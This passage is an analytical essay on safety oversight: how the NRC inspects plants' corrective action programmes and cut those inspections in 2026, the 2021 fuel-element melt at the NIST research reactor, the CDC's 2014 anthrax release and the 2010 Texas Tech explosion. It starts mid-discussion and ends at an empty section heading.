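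If a plant mishandles 5 percent of its entries, a random sample of 10 has only a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). A sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance. Inspectors rarely have time for 60, so they tend to choose the problems that matter most to safety. They find serious mistakes sooner this way, but they can't use the error rate in a hand-picked sample to estimate the plant's overall rate.

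### What an audit can miss

Audits are good at finding late repairs, skipped steps and recurring faults, because in each case two records disagree. They are much weaker at finding errors when all the records agree. Kewaunee's test procedure set too low a limit for its pumps, so an auditor who compared each test with the procedure could have accepted as passes some tests that should have failed. Finding that mistake required checking the limit against the accident analysis.

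An audit may also fail when a crew destroys the evidence. The NRC inspector who found failed leak tests at Three Mile Island in 1978 found them on a desk, not in the official files. Counting the results would not have helped much either. A test due every 72 hours should leave at least 60 results in 180 days, but a crew that repeats each test until it passes and keeps only the pass will have all 60. The auditor would need a separate record of every run, such as a computer log the crew could not edit.

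An auditor cannot easily tell whether the stated cause of a problem is the true one. The best evidence is usually whether the problem stopped after the repair. At Davis-Besse, the monitors' filters kept collecting rust after the company reversed the pipe change it had blamed, but an auditor could have seen this only by reading several years of entries together.

### How the NRC inspects these programmes

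NRC inspectors follow Inspection Procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)*, which the agency has revised repeatedly. The table compares the 2023 version with the one that took effect on 1 September 2026.

| Activity | 2023 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during other routine inspections | 10–15 percent of the time for those inspections | 10–15 percent |
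| Trend reviews, twice a year | 16–24 hours a year | 20–24 hours a year |
| Detailed follow-up of selected problems | 4 to 8 problems a year, 64–84 hours at a two-reactor site | 7 to 9 problems a year, 90–110 hours |
| Team inspection | 212–288 hours every two years | 64–81 hours every three years |

Resident inspectors, who work at the plant, also review problem reports daily. The NRC moved the instructions for these reviews to a different part of its manual in December 2021.

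In the trend reviews, inspectors look for repeated or related problems that might point to something more serious. They can search beyond the corrective action programme, for example in lists of equipment that mechanics repeatedly repair. The NRC suggests looking for signs that a plant has got used to a fault, such as staff deciding to use a defective part as it is, loosening an acceptance criterion or accepting a smaller safety margin. An inspector who looked at changes to acceptance criteria might have noticed Grand Gulf's weaker baseline for its service water pump.

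For the detailed follow-ups, inspectors choose a few problems and check whether the plant responded to each in proportion to its importance. They can draw on the plant's event reports, its internal audits, warnings from other plants, and concerns that employees raised outside the normal chain of command. The inspectors may be based at the site, at another plant or in an NRC office.

In the team inspection, inspectors judge whether the programme as a whole works, based on how well the plant identifies, evaluates and corrects problems. Among other things, they check that staff report even small problems and promptly tell the control room about anything that could affect safety equipment. They also check that when a plant postpones or cancels a repair, someone evaluates the risk of waiting. For serious problems, the plant should later review whether its correction worked.

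The team looks back at least five years for part of its sample. The NRC wants this longer review to include problems that can worsen with age, such as boric acid deposits. The requirement comes from the Davis-Besse inquiry. Inspectors reading only one year's entries could easily see an acid leak that somebody had reported, explained and closed, and miss that the same explanation appeared several times over five years.

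Inspectors can also interview staff about whether they feel free to raise concerns. The NRC wants them to speak mostly to non-supervisory staff from several departments and with different amounts of experience. In group interviews, everyone should be at the same supervisory level. The suggested questions include whether reporting a problem is worth the time, whether a supervisor has to approve each entry, and how managers react when a safety concern threatens the schedule. Inspectors should also watch for staff who stay quiet because reporting another problem would add to their workload, as could easily have happened at Davis-Besse.

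The NRC's *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2026) allows inspection teams to report weaknesses too minor to count as formal findings, but they must support any negative conclusion with examples. A team can therefore report a pattern of minor lapses that no single finding would show.

### How the team inspection shrank

The NRC changed the team inspection to once every two years in January 2002, about seven weeks before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. It kept that interval for 24 years. By 2026, Congress, in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and the president, in a 2025 order, had told the agency to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome.

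In February 2026 the agency's executive director for operations proposed ending the routine team inspection. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) suggested adding its contents to the yearly follow-ups, which resident inspectors would mostly handle. Regional offices could still send a team if they had concerns about a plant. The change was part of a plan to cut routine inspection at a typical site by 38 percent, from about 2,000 hours a year to 1,245.

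King based the case for ending the team inspection largely on its past findings. The NRC grades findings by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. Over ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under Procedure 71152, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were white, and none of these came from a team inspection. Inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their daily work and in the yearly follow-ups than in team inspections.

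King also argued that plants had become safer. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s. He acknowledged that without large teams, inspectors might miss hidden faults, and that with fewer hours they might be slower to notice early signs of decline.

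The commissioners disagreed with King about the team. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* (SECY-26-0014 is the NRC's label for King's proposal), Crowell called the justification "problematic" because it misrepresented the purpose of the team's inspection, which is to check whether a plant can find and fix its own problems before they become significant. He also wanted inspectors from outside the site to do this, since they could be more objective and could compare plants.

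Crowell's objection is a good one. The lack of white findings is probably not bad luck, because the team took up a large share of the inspection time. But a team would find mostly minor problems whether it was catching weaknesses early or wasting its time, so inspectors can't judge its value by counting white findings. A better test would compare what happened at plants after a critical team report with what happened after a favourable one.

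Marzano warned that ending the inspection alongside several other changes could turn a proactive process into a reactive one (*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, 2026). Wright thought resident inspectors would lack the "fresh perspective" of a visiting team (*Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Weaver agreed that better performance justified less oversight, but still wanted to keep a smaller team (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Crowell accepted that the inspection had suffered from "scope creep" because the NRC kept adding to it after events at plants.

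King's proposal would also raise the threshold for documenting a finding. Inspectors would generally record a problem with safety equipment as a finding only if it made the equipment inoperable or unavailable. If a generator bearing ran hot but the generator still counted as operable, the problem would be minor. The plant would still have to correct any breach of the rules, but many such problems would appear only in the plant's own programme. Checks on that programme therefore become more important as the NRC spends less time on them.

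Some NRC staff had made a similar point. The sign-off sheet for King's proposal records an objection from Region III, the office that oversees Davis-Besse. The NRC has not published the staff objection, but Crowell described a staff view that the higher threshold and the loss of the team inspection would together leave a gap in which problems could grow before anyone dealt with them.

The commission announced its decision on 25 March 2026. Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, told staff to keep the team inspection but hold it every three years, with two fewer members, and examine only the corrective action programme. Staff had set out this option in the NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision*. The commission also approved the higher threshold. In the NRC's press release, chairman Ho Nieh said the changes would "right-size"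 oversight and reflected the industry's high level of safety.

The commission did not say how many hours the smaller inspection should take. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC slides by Obadina and Siwy, gave it 105 to 121 hours. In September the agency reduced this to 64 to 81 hours, enough for two inspectors to work for a week. Averaged over the years between visits, the team inspection fell from about 125 hours a year to between 21 and 27, a cut of roughly 80 percent. The slides present the change as an increase from zero to 35 hours a year, apparently because they use King's proposal to abolish the routine inspection as the baseline.

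The additional follow-ups make up for some of this. The yearly total for trend reviews, follow-ups and the team inspection at a two-reactor site still fell by about a third, from about 219 hours to between 131 and 161. The team also used to cover four subjects, and Obadina and Siwy list three of them as optional topics for the follow-ups: the use of lessons from other plants, the plant's audits of itself, and whether staff feel free to raise concerns. A site could therefore go several years without an inspector choosing to study the last of these in depth.

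The commission also changed the engineering team inspection, which looks for hidden design and maintenance faults, to once every three years. Crowell and Marzano had wanted it every year. NRC staff plan to assess the changes by December 2028. Marzano had asked for a further assessment in December 2029, at the end of the first three-year cycle of team inspections, before the agency considered making them optional.

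### Reading an audit's error rates

The error rates from an audit are easy to misread. Suppose an auditor samples issues at a site and finds that staff resolved 14 percent late, took inadequate corrective action on 6 percent and documented 10 percent inadequately.

These groups may overlap, so anywhere from 14 to 30 percent of issues could have at least one fault. The 6 percent is probably the most worrying figure, because the hazard may remain after everyone believes it has gone. If a repair is late, people at least know it isn't done. Poor documentation is harder to judge, since the site may have fixed the problem properly but left an auditor no way to confirm it.

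Sites may also differ in how small a problem they record and how firm a deadline they set for the repair, and both affect the percentage of problems resolved late. Suppose a site records 100 substantial problems and resolves 14 of them late, a rate of 14 percent. If it also recorded 400 small problems and fixed them all on time, its late rate would fall to 2.8 percent, even though it handled the substantial problems no better. Firmer deadlines would raise the rate, because a repair without a due date can't be late. To compare two sites, an auditor has to use problems that are similarly serious and have similarly firm deadlines.

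### Do many entries mean a bad plant?

The number of entries in a plant's corrective action programme depends on how many problems the plant has and what share of them staff report, so a plant with a longer list may have fewer problems. Suppose one plant has 1,000 problems a year and its staff report 90 percent of them, while another has 2,000 and its staff report 30 percent. The first plant will have 900 entries and the second 600.

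The NRC counts reporting at a low threshold as a success and does not take a short list of entries as reassurance. It warns inspectors that a lack of entries from one department may mean staff there are not reporting enough.

A long list of recorded faults is not necessarily a good sign, because staff may be entering the same fault every month without anyone fixing it. It helps to know who found the problems and how. If an inspector walks through a building and notices 20 faults, and the plant already has entries for 18 of them, its staff are probably reporting well. If it has entries for only five, the total number of entries is a poor measure of safety. The NRC asks inspectors to compare what they find with what the plant has found.

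Complaints that workers take to the NRC are a clearer warning, because a worker who goes to the regulator may have given up on the plant's own system. Under the procedure, inspectors should note a sudden rise in these complaints, for example to twice the industry average, and totals that stay far above average for two years. However, workers who fear retaliation may not complain to anyone, so a low number of complaints proves little.

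A regulator can also discourage reporting by penalising plants for the problems they find. In January 2026 the commission decided that a white finding would no longer count towards additional NRC oversight if the plant had identified the problem itself, although inspectors still follow it up, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026). The change gives plants less reason to keep quiet, but a plant with several white findings could now avoid closer scrutiny if it found the problems itself.

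The same difficulty affects the NRC's own statistics. King noted that green findings fell after 2015 partly because the agency trained inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently, and that the 2020 low reflected the pandemic. He therefore gave more weight to measures such as sudden shutdowns, which are hard to overlook or hide. Crowell added that King's comparison of inspection hours in 2000 and 2026 left out a peak of nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012, so the agency had already cut hours substantially. With fewer hours and a higher threshold from 2026, inspectors will probably document fewer green findings even if the plants are no safer.

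## The fuel damage at the NIST research reactor, 2021

The NRC also licenses research reactors, which it inspects far less than power plants. On 3 February 2021 a fuel element partly melted in one of them, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Staff had left the element loose after refuelling a month earlier and had missed this in their checks.

NIST is a US government agency best known for its work on measurement. Its reactor produces beams of neutrons that scientists use to study materials such as medicines and fuel cells. It does not generate electricity. Crews run it day and night for about 38 days, then stop it for about ten days for refuelling and maintenance. Demand for the beams is heavy, and Phillips (2022) calls the centre an "oversubscribed workhorse" in *Assessment of NCNR and NIST Related to the February 3, 2021 Incident*.

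### How the latch checks failed

The reactor holds 30 fuel elements, and each has a latch that rotates into a notch in a metal plate. If the latch is loose, flowing coolant can push the element out of position. Operators could not see the latches and worked from above with special tools.

The licence required operators to check every element they had moved before running the reactor again. They could measure its height with the coolant pumps running, try to turn its head in the latching direction, or look at the latch. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022) concludes that they did none of these checks properly on 4 January 2021.

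Video suggests that operators latched the element correctly when they first put it in. They then had trouble lowering a tool onto it to measure its height, and probably knocked the latch loose. The check seems to have caused the fault, and the gauge was too imprecise to reveal it. NIST had replaced its refuelling tools between 2016 and 2020, and the new ones had different dimensions. Operators could no longer use height to tell a latched element from a partly latched one, although the licence still allowed that method.

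On the evening shift, two other operators did the final check. One had never done it or been trained to do it, and the other had done it once, more than two years earlier. The procedure was to turn the tool only anticlockwise. They turned it clockwise, which can undo a latch, and bypassed a clutch meant to prevent this. One operator remembered being told to do it that way, and his colleague assumed he knew the method. Neither used the written procedure, and the crew chief was busy in the control room.

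Following the procedure might not have been enough, because it called for lining up the tool with a mark that did not exist and did not describe the signs of a partly latched element. A pre-2007 version had step-by-step instructions for every position in the core. After the accident, staff found three more elements that were not fully latched, so the crew had passed at least four that should have failed.

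### What the operators saw on 3 February

In the weeks before the restart, crews switched the main coolant pumps on and off more than 40 times, partly to keep a cooling tower from freezing. This probably moved the loose element. It ended up tilted and raised three or four inches (8 to 10 cm), where it received too little coolant.

The crew began the start-up at 8:16 a.m. They held the reactor at half power for at least five minutes, as the procedure required, then began raising it to full power at about 9:10. At 87 percent, power suddenly dropped to about 50 percent, although nobody had reduced it. Radiation readings began to climb within about 30 seconds. The reactor shut down automatically about 90 seconds after the drop, when radiation in the exhaust stack reached the alarm level.

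The operators made sure the reactor was safe and left the building. They declared an emergency alert at 9:16 and called the NRC at 9:45. Six people needed decontamination. Nobody outside the site could have received as much as 0.5 millirem, compared with an annual limit of 100.

The crew might have stopped the start-up at half power. NIST staff knew from earlier cases that an unlatched element could make the power reading swing by 5 percent or more, while normal swings were about 1 percent. But nobody had put this in the start-up procedure, which required operators to watch for "abnormal" fluctuations without giving a numerical acceptance criterion or explaining what the fluctuations might mean.

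NIST first said that the swings on 3 February were only 1 to 2 percent and that operators were unlikely to have seen them. After NRC inspectors questioned this, NIST reanalysed the data and found that the swings were closer to 5 percent. NIST had taken the lower figure from data that did not match what the control room recorder displayed.

NIST took a month to establish how bad the damage was. On 2 March, after filming the core, it told the NRC that the fuel's metal casing had exceeded its safety limit of 450°C. It then needed the agency's permission to restart.

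### Root causes and old warnings

An internal team, drawn mostly from the department that ran the reactor and chaired by its head, named five root causes:

- inadequate training
- inconsistent supervision
- a procedure that left out necessary steps
- staff who did not follow procedures
- equipment that could not confirm a latch

A subcommittee of the centre's safety committee agreed and added two more causes. It blamed staff turnover, worn and replaced tools, and a shift rotation under which some crews rarely refuelled the reactor. It also blamed complacency among the operations staff.

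The NRC found seven violations. NIST had exceeded the temperature limit, run the reactor with a fuel element out of place, failed to do a valid latch check, and changed its tools without amending its licence. Its procedures for refuelling, start-up and emergencies were also inadequate. NIST had identified five of the seven itself.

The inspectors considered NIST's analysis incomplete. The internal team had discussed two earlier cases of unlatched fuel, in 1981 and 1993, but the inspectors learned of others in 1984, 1986, 2003, 2004, 2008 and 2009, which NIST had barely documented. NIST's corrective action programme held only seven open entries from the year before the accident, and most staff did not use it, taking concerns to managers instead. Staff felt free to do so and to stop work, but many said that getting a problem resolved was hard work, and they did not always hear the outcome.

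Outside auditors had warned NIST about most of this. In 2012 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended a corrective action programme, better procedures and training, and an assessment of safety culture. The centre's own audit committee raised these subjects again in 2014 and 2017. In March 2019 it was still asking for a formal corrective action programme, and that October it reported complacency.

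According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023), the committee noticed in one audit that the shift rotation gave each crew the same jobs in every cycle, and recommended changing it. Managers therefore had the warning in writing before the accident. NRC inspectors had also read the audit reports and praised NIST's response to them.

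### The terms of the 2022 order

The NRC and NIST settled the case through mediation. Under the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License of National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2022), both sides agreed that the seven violations had occurred and were Severity Level 1, the most serious level. The NRC would normally have proposed a fine of up to $432,000, but waived it because of the corrective actions NIST had taken and promised.

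Some of those actions changed the latch check. A second person now repeats the rotation check, and operators also inspect the latches with a camera and no longer rely on height. No tool may touch an element after the last camera inspection. The start-up procedure now explains how to evaluate abnormal swings. NIST also gave all its operators 40 hours of training and began hiring for a fifth shift, so that crews would have time for training and maintenance.

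Other organisational terms required NIST to set up a system for finding and resolving problems, pay more attention to employees' concerns, create a panel to monitor safety culture, and commission outside assessments of its programmes and culture. NIST also had to send the first culture assessment to the NRC with a written response. According to NIST's *Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment and Response*, it could either say how and when it would carry out a recommendation or justify not doing so. This requirement was probably the most useful of these terms, given how long NIST had gone without fully carrying out its auditors' advice.

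The NRC authorised the restart on 9 March 2023, according to its *Event at the National Institute of Standards and Technology*. The agency had done its own inspections, but the outside assessors had not yet begun their main visit, so it did not yet have an independent judgement of the culture it had criticised.

### Assessing the safety culture

NIST hired a contractor, Advanced Technologies and Laboratories International, for the first assessment. The assessors surveyed staff who ran or directly supported the reactor, and 96 percent responded. They also held 23 individual interviews and 14 focus groups, reviewed nine programmes, and watched meetings and a low-power start-up. They compared their findings with the NRC's traits of a healthy safety culture.

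The *Independent Third-Party Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment* (2023) rates the culture as "Marginally Effective". Three of the nine programmes were marginally effective, and the other six were not effective, mostly because they were new or unfinished. The assessors saw progress and a good deal of effort but concluded that much work remained.

The survey suggested a much better safety culture than the interviews did. Over 90 percent of respondents said they had a basic understanding of nuclear safety culture, but only two of the more than 50 people in the interviews and focus groups recognised that it had to do with behaviour. Many respondents, including several managers, gave the same or nearly the same score to all 79 statements. Average scores were well above those the assessors had seen at nuclear power plants with average performance. The same was true of a survey in 2021, the year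 the fuel melted. A regulator that relied only on questionnaires would have thought NIST's safety culture was unusually good.

When the assessors asked what the reactor needed most, staff most often said more operators. Several people also described the relationship between operators and the group that maintains the instruments as possibly "toxic". The 12 recommendations included hiring more operators, coaching managers, setting a clear threshold for reporting problems, and creating an independent channel for employees' concerns.

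*NBSR Recovery* (Newton, 2023), a set of NIST slides from the same month, lists problem identification and resolution as complete under the order. But the assessors were still advising NIST to finish assessing that programme and to establish what staff should report. NIST may have completed the step the order required, but it did not yet have a working programme.

The order also required follow-up assessments. The NRC released NIST's *Second Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Report* (2024) in June 2024. The third assessment took place between March and May 2025. The centre director's letter to the NRC, *Third Nuclear Safety Culture Assessment Report* (Adams, 2025), lists 19 strengths and positive observations and 14 areas that needed improvement or attention. These totals can't show how good the culture was, because they don't reflect how important each finding was.

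NIST says in *Integrated Safety Culture at NCNR*, a web page it updated in July 2026, that it has completed every action in the order. It says the three assessments provide evidence of a "strengthened" culture and "consistently show" that the centre has "significantly improved". This goes further than the 2023 assessors, who described their work as an initial benchmark, found the supporting programmes ineffective overall, and distrusted the high survey scores. The culture may well have improved since then, and 14 findings in 2025 are compatible with that. But someone who read only NIST's summary would not learn that its first assessors had rated the culture as marginal.

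### Why research reactors have lighter rules

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" on research reactors that will protect the public and national security. Congress wanted to allow widespread and varied research. The lower physical hazard also justifies lighter regulation. NIST's reactor runs at close to atmospheric pressure, with coolant leaving the core at about 46°C, while a power reactor like Davis-Besse holds much hotter water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch. NIST's safety analysis had assumed that an entire fuel element could melt, and the reactor's building and filters could contain most of the radioactive material.

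The table compares oversight of a typical power plant with oversight of NIST before the accident. The figures for NIST come from the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

| | Power plant | NIST reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Based at the plant | Two week-long visits a year |
| Planned inspection time | About 2,000 hours a year before the 2026 cuts | About 80 hours a year |
| Corrective action programme | Required | Not required |
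| Safety culture in routine inspections | Since 2006 | Not included |

From 2016 to 2020 the NRC had an average of four qualified inspectors for 30 research reactors. It allowed four hours a year for checking fuel movements at a reactor like NIST's. The NIST reactor refuelled about eight times a year, and each refuelling took around 12 hours. In those five years no inspector watched a latch check there.

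Inspectors relied mostly on paperwork and missed some of what it contained. NIST's refuelling logs recorded partly latched elements four times. Operators had also noted more than ten uses of a special tool needed for partly latched elements. One NRC official said inspectors might have missed these comments, and another said they had not followed them up. An official also said that the refuelling procedure seemed reasonable on paper, and that an inspector would have had to talk to operators or watch them to learn that the mark on the plate was missing.

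The Inspector General found similar weaknesses elsewhere. The NRC opened an inquiry in 2005 into fuel elements stuck in the core of the Aerotest reactor in California. It closed the inquiry in 2007 because the company had a plan to replace the elements. The company's records for the 2007 inspection listed 20 stuck elements and noted a crack in another. Aerotest stopped running the reactor in 2010, and staff later found damage in 22 elements.

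### Did the lighter rules matter at NIST?

Lighter rules explain only part of the accident. NIST's licence already required latch checks, adequate written procedures and a yearly audit of whether the centre had corrected safety problems. The crew would have broken the same rules at a power plant. The NRC had the authority to inspect more effectively. Its guidance encouraged inspectors to watch fuel movements, and they had three to seven chances a year to do so at NIST, but they scheduled visits mainly to meet the required frequency.

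The lack of a requirement for a corrective action programme probably mattered more. A working programme would have collected decades of reports of unlatched elements in one place. Someone might then have asked why the elements kept coming loose and added the 5 percent warning sign to the start-up procedure. The NRC inspectors thought that the improvements NIST later planned for its problem-reporting systems might have prevented the accident had they been in place. A legal requirement would have made the accident less likely but might not have prevented it, since Davis-Besse had such a programme and its staff still misread the warnings.

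More inspection time, even if far short of 2,000 hours, might also have helped. An inspector who watched one latch check with the procedure in hand could have noticed that the mark was missing, and perhaps that operators worked from memory.

The lighter rules protected the public, since doses outside the site were tiny, but they served research less well. About 3,000 researchers a year had depended on the reactor, which stayed shut for 25 months. According to Newton, it was still running at only 1 megawatt of its usual 20 in June 2023, because NIST needed more licensed operators before it could raise the power.

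## Safety checks in research laboratories: the CDC in 2014 and Texas Tech in 2010

The NIST reactor's licence required staff to check every fuel element they moved, but in many research laboratories the people who plan an experiment also decide how to check that it is safe. In June 2014, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, relied on such a check and moved anthrax samples that might still have been alive out of a high-containment laboratory. At Texas Tech University in January 2010, a student made roughly 100 times as much of an explosive as his professors thought they had allowed, and some of it went off as he stirred it.

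### How anthrax samples left containment

The CDC laboratory in Atlanta supports about 150 other laboratories that respond to biological and chemical threats. Its staff wanted to know whether a mass spectrometer, a machine that can identify bacteria from their proteins, would detect anthrax faster than existing methods. The machines were in laboratories with less protection against dangerous bacteria, so staff had to kill the bacteria before moving samples there.

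According to the CDC's report on its own inquiry (CDC, 2014), the laboratory borrowed a method from colleagues who had used it on *Brucella*, another dangerous bacterium. The method was to soak the bacteria in acid for ten minutes, spread some of the liquid on a plate of nutrients and keep it warm for 48 hours. If nothing grew, the laboratory treated the sample as sterile. But unlike *Brucella*, anthrax bacteria can form spores, a dormant state that resists chemicals.

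The colleagues' written instructions left out the sterility check. A scientist on the project, who was fairly new to the laboratory, discussed the method with them by telephone and came to believe that 24 hours was long enough. On 5 June the scientist treated anthrax and seven other kinds of bacteria. Nothing had grown a day later, and over the next week the scientist took samples to the less protected laboratories.

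The scientist meant to sterilise the used plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door, and the plates went back into the incubator. On 13 June a second scientist took them out to discard them and saw anthrax growing on one. CDC acknowledges that nobody would have discovered the problem if the plates had gone into the steriliser as planned.

The liquid on the plate had spent only ten minutes in acid, while the samples that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, so the growth did not prove that live anthrax had left. In later experiments, the 24-hour treatment killed all the ordinary cells, but four colonies grew from 50,000 treated spores. CDC concluded that it was extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that staff had come into contact with live anthrax.

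Reading the plates early was an obvious mistake, but CDC was not sure that waiting 48 hours would have prevented the release. The treatment had damaged the bacteria, and chemicals carried over onto the plate could have held back their growth. A plate also tests only the liquid spread on it. If a sample contains four live spores and a scientist spreads a tenth of it on a plate, there is a 66 percent chance that the plate gets none of them (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66), in which case nothing will grow however long the scientist waits.

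The 48-hour limit came from work on *Brucella*, and the laboratory had not shown that it worked for anthrax. Two published papers had called for filtering anthrax samples to remove spores, and one of them had found that the acid method did not sterilise anthrax.

### The missing plan and the missing second check

The CDC said the main cause was the lack of a written study plan approved by senior scientists. A reviewer who remembered that anthrax forms spores would probably have asked for a filter. A reviewer might also have asked why a first trial needed a deadly strain. The supervisor thought harmless strains might give a different reading, but the manufacturer said the machine could not distinguish strains of the same species.

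The laboratory had no written procedure for certifying that protein samples contained no live bacteria, and the laboratories that received them did not ask for proof. It did have a procedure for DNA samples. In 2006 it had sent supposedly dead anthrax to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which tested the material on arrival and found live bacteria. CDC then tightened the DNA procedure by requiring the head of the laboratory to sign before any anthrax DNA left. The scientist in 2014 knew that staff always filtered anthrax DNA, but assumed that protein samples did not need filtering because the *Brucella* instructions did not include that step.

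The 2006 correction therefore covered only the kind of sample that had caused trouble. CDC counted four other releases or mix-ups of this sort in the previous decade. Frieden, then CDC's director, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had corrected individual incidents but had not dealt effectively with the broader pattern.

On 19 June CDC announced that it was monitoring about 75 staff or giving them antibiotics, according to Infection Control Today's *CDC Lab Determines Possible Staff Exposure to Anthrax* (2014). It eventually recommended antibiotics for 81, then decided on 30 June that only about half of them had been at any risk. Nobody fell ill. Working out who had been near the samples was hard, partly because staff sometimes followed colleagues through locked doors without swiping their own cards.

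*U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling* (Begley, Morgan and Steenhuysen, 2014) reports that a separate inspection by the US Department of Agriculture found that some workers waited five days for an examination and that people kept entering one of the affected laboratories without approval. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *Anthrax, Bird Flu Probe Reveals Serious Biosafety Lapses by CDC* (2014), the inspectors gave CDC their findings a day before CDC published its own report, which lacked the same details.

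CDC staff reported the anthrax growth immediately, but another of the agency's laboratories took much longer to report a different mistake. Early in 2014, it accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with the dangerous H5N1 strain and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. Scientists there noticed in May and told the CDC laboratory, but Frieden, the CDC's director, did not hear about it until July. A CDC review that August found that poor understanding of the reporting rules had contributed to the delay.

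### Ten grams of explosive at Texas Tech

The Texas Tech group was making new explosives to help the Department of Homeland Security learn to detect them. In its case study *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes how the batches grew. The two professors in charge believed they had set a limit of 100 milligrams. They told some students and expected senior students to pass it on, but nobody wrote it down. None of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict limit, and they thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

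About a month before the accident, a fifth-year student and a first-year student began making a nickel compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They had to run several tests that each used up some of the compound. In one, they dropped a hammer on it to see how easily it exploded, which took 15 to 20 milligrams per drop. Finishing the tests would have taken several batches, and the students worried that the batches might differ, so they made a single batch of about 10 grams. They did not consult the professors, and no rule required them to.

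Using one batch made scientific sense because the results would be easier to compare, but the safety reasoning was much weaker. Small amounts wet with water or the solvent hexane had not exploded on impact, and the students assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way.

On 7 January the fifth-year student put about half the batch in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the lumps. He wore goggles but took them off when he finished. When he came back to stir the powder once more, it exploded. He lost three fingers, injured an eye and suffered burns to his hands and face.

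The same research groups had come close to serious accidents twice, about three years earlier. In one case, a student confused units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A professor learned of it only by asking about the amount at a group meeting, and immediately divided the material into smaller portions. In the other, a reaction began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs, and the frightened student fled. People remembered the lesson that she should have stayed to brief the emergency services, but the board thought they should also have noticed that nobody had assessed the reaction's dangers in advance.

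Nobody reported the 30-gram mistake outside the research groups, and some students in the groups did not learn of the two events until after the 2010 explosion. However, the injured student had watched the professor deal with the 30 grams, so an incident report would have told him little new. A written limit and a duty to ask before exceeding it would probably have helped more.

### Who could stop the work

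The professors could have stopped the experiment, but they did not know about the large batch. University safety inspectors often found violations in the chemistry department's 118 laboratories and reported them to the professor concerned and the department chair, but often nobody fixed them. The safety office had no power to close a laboratory and saw itself as a consultant.

Texas Tech's safety office reported to the vice president for administration and finance. Professors answered to their chair, the dean and the provost, and nobody expected the safety office to send its findings to the provost. The chair was supposed to look after safety but also had research to run. Some professors thought that inspectors who reported violations to the chair were "building a case" against them.

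After the explosion, all the universities in the project voluntarily stopped their work on explosives, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. A panel of outside experts recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, but the Texas Tech professors chose 50 milligrams. The panel based its limit on the Navy's finding that 500 milligrams could injure someone but not permanently. The university moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money. The project also introduced yearly safety visits, with a stop-work order for any laboratory that fails to correct its weaknesses.

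### Laboratories and operating plants compared

*Safe Science* (2014), a National Research Council study of university chemistry laboratories, suggests that Texas Tech's arrangements were not unusual. The committee that wrote it had members from universities, industry and a national laboratory. The table compares a typical university laboratory with a nuclear power plant.

| | Nuclear power plant | University laboratory |
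|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | In the licence before operation begins | Often unwritten, and hard to calculate for a new substance |
| Written procedures | Required for safety tests | Vary from one group to the next |
| Who may stop work | Senior operator on shift, managers, regulator | Mainly the professor in charge |
| Turnover | Licensed crews who know one reactor well | Mostly trainees, who leave when they finish |
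| Rewards | Income from electricity | Grants, papers and degrees |

Researchers could have chosen a 500-milligram limit without knowing exactly how the nickel compound behaved, because the Navy based that figure on how badly an explosion of that size could hurt someone. Ignorance about a new substance is therefore a weaker excuse for having no limit than it first seems.

Texas Tech's written safety plan followed a federal standard that deals mainly with toxic chemicals, so it required written procedures for carcinogens, for example, but not for explosives. The professors had not read all of the plan. The students' notebooks had no dates and did not always give quantities, and investigators had to reconstruct events mainly from interviews.

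The National Research Council compares a professor to the owner of a small business, and university leaders to a mayor who can send inspectors but does not run the business. Department chairs usually serve three to five years and then return to being colleagues of the people they supervised, so they have a reason to avoid conflict.

High turnover makes it risky to pass on safety rules by word of mouth. In some departments, new students try out about three laboratories, spending three weeks to three months in each, and may do experiments in all of them. Many come from undergraduate courses that have reduced quantities and hazards, which makes teaching safer but gives students less practice at judging risk.

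Universities usually decide promotions on teaching, research and service, and few seem to ask professors what they have done for safety. Some students regard time spent on safety as time lost from their dissertations. The CDC scientists wanted data for a joint grant proposal, although the agency does not report that this made anyone hurry. Plant managers face commercial pressure too, as at Davis-Besse, but a regulator can order their plants to shut down.

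CDC only partly fits the right-hand column. Its laboratory was part of a government agency with several layers of management and was subject to federal rules for dangerous pathogens. Yet a new scientist could start an experiment with deadly bacteria without an approved plan. Industrial research laboratories also explore new processes, but the committee thought that their staff, from the chief executive down, had a clearer idea of why safety mattered. The weaknesses at CDC and Texas Tech may therefore stem less from research itself than from not requiring anyone outside the experiment to approve it.

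### How much goes unreported

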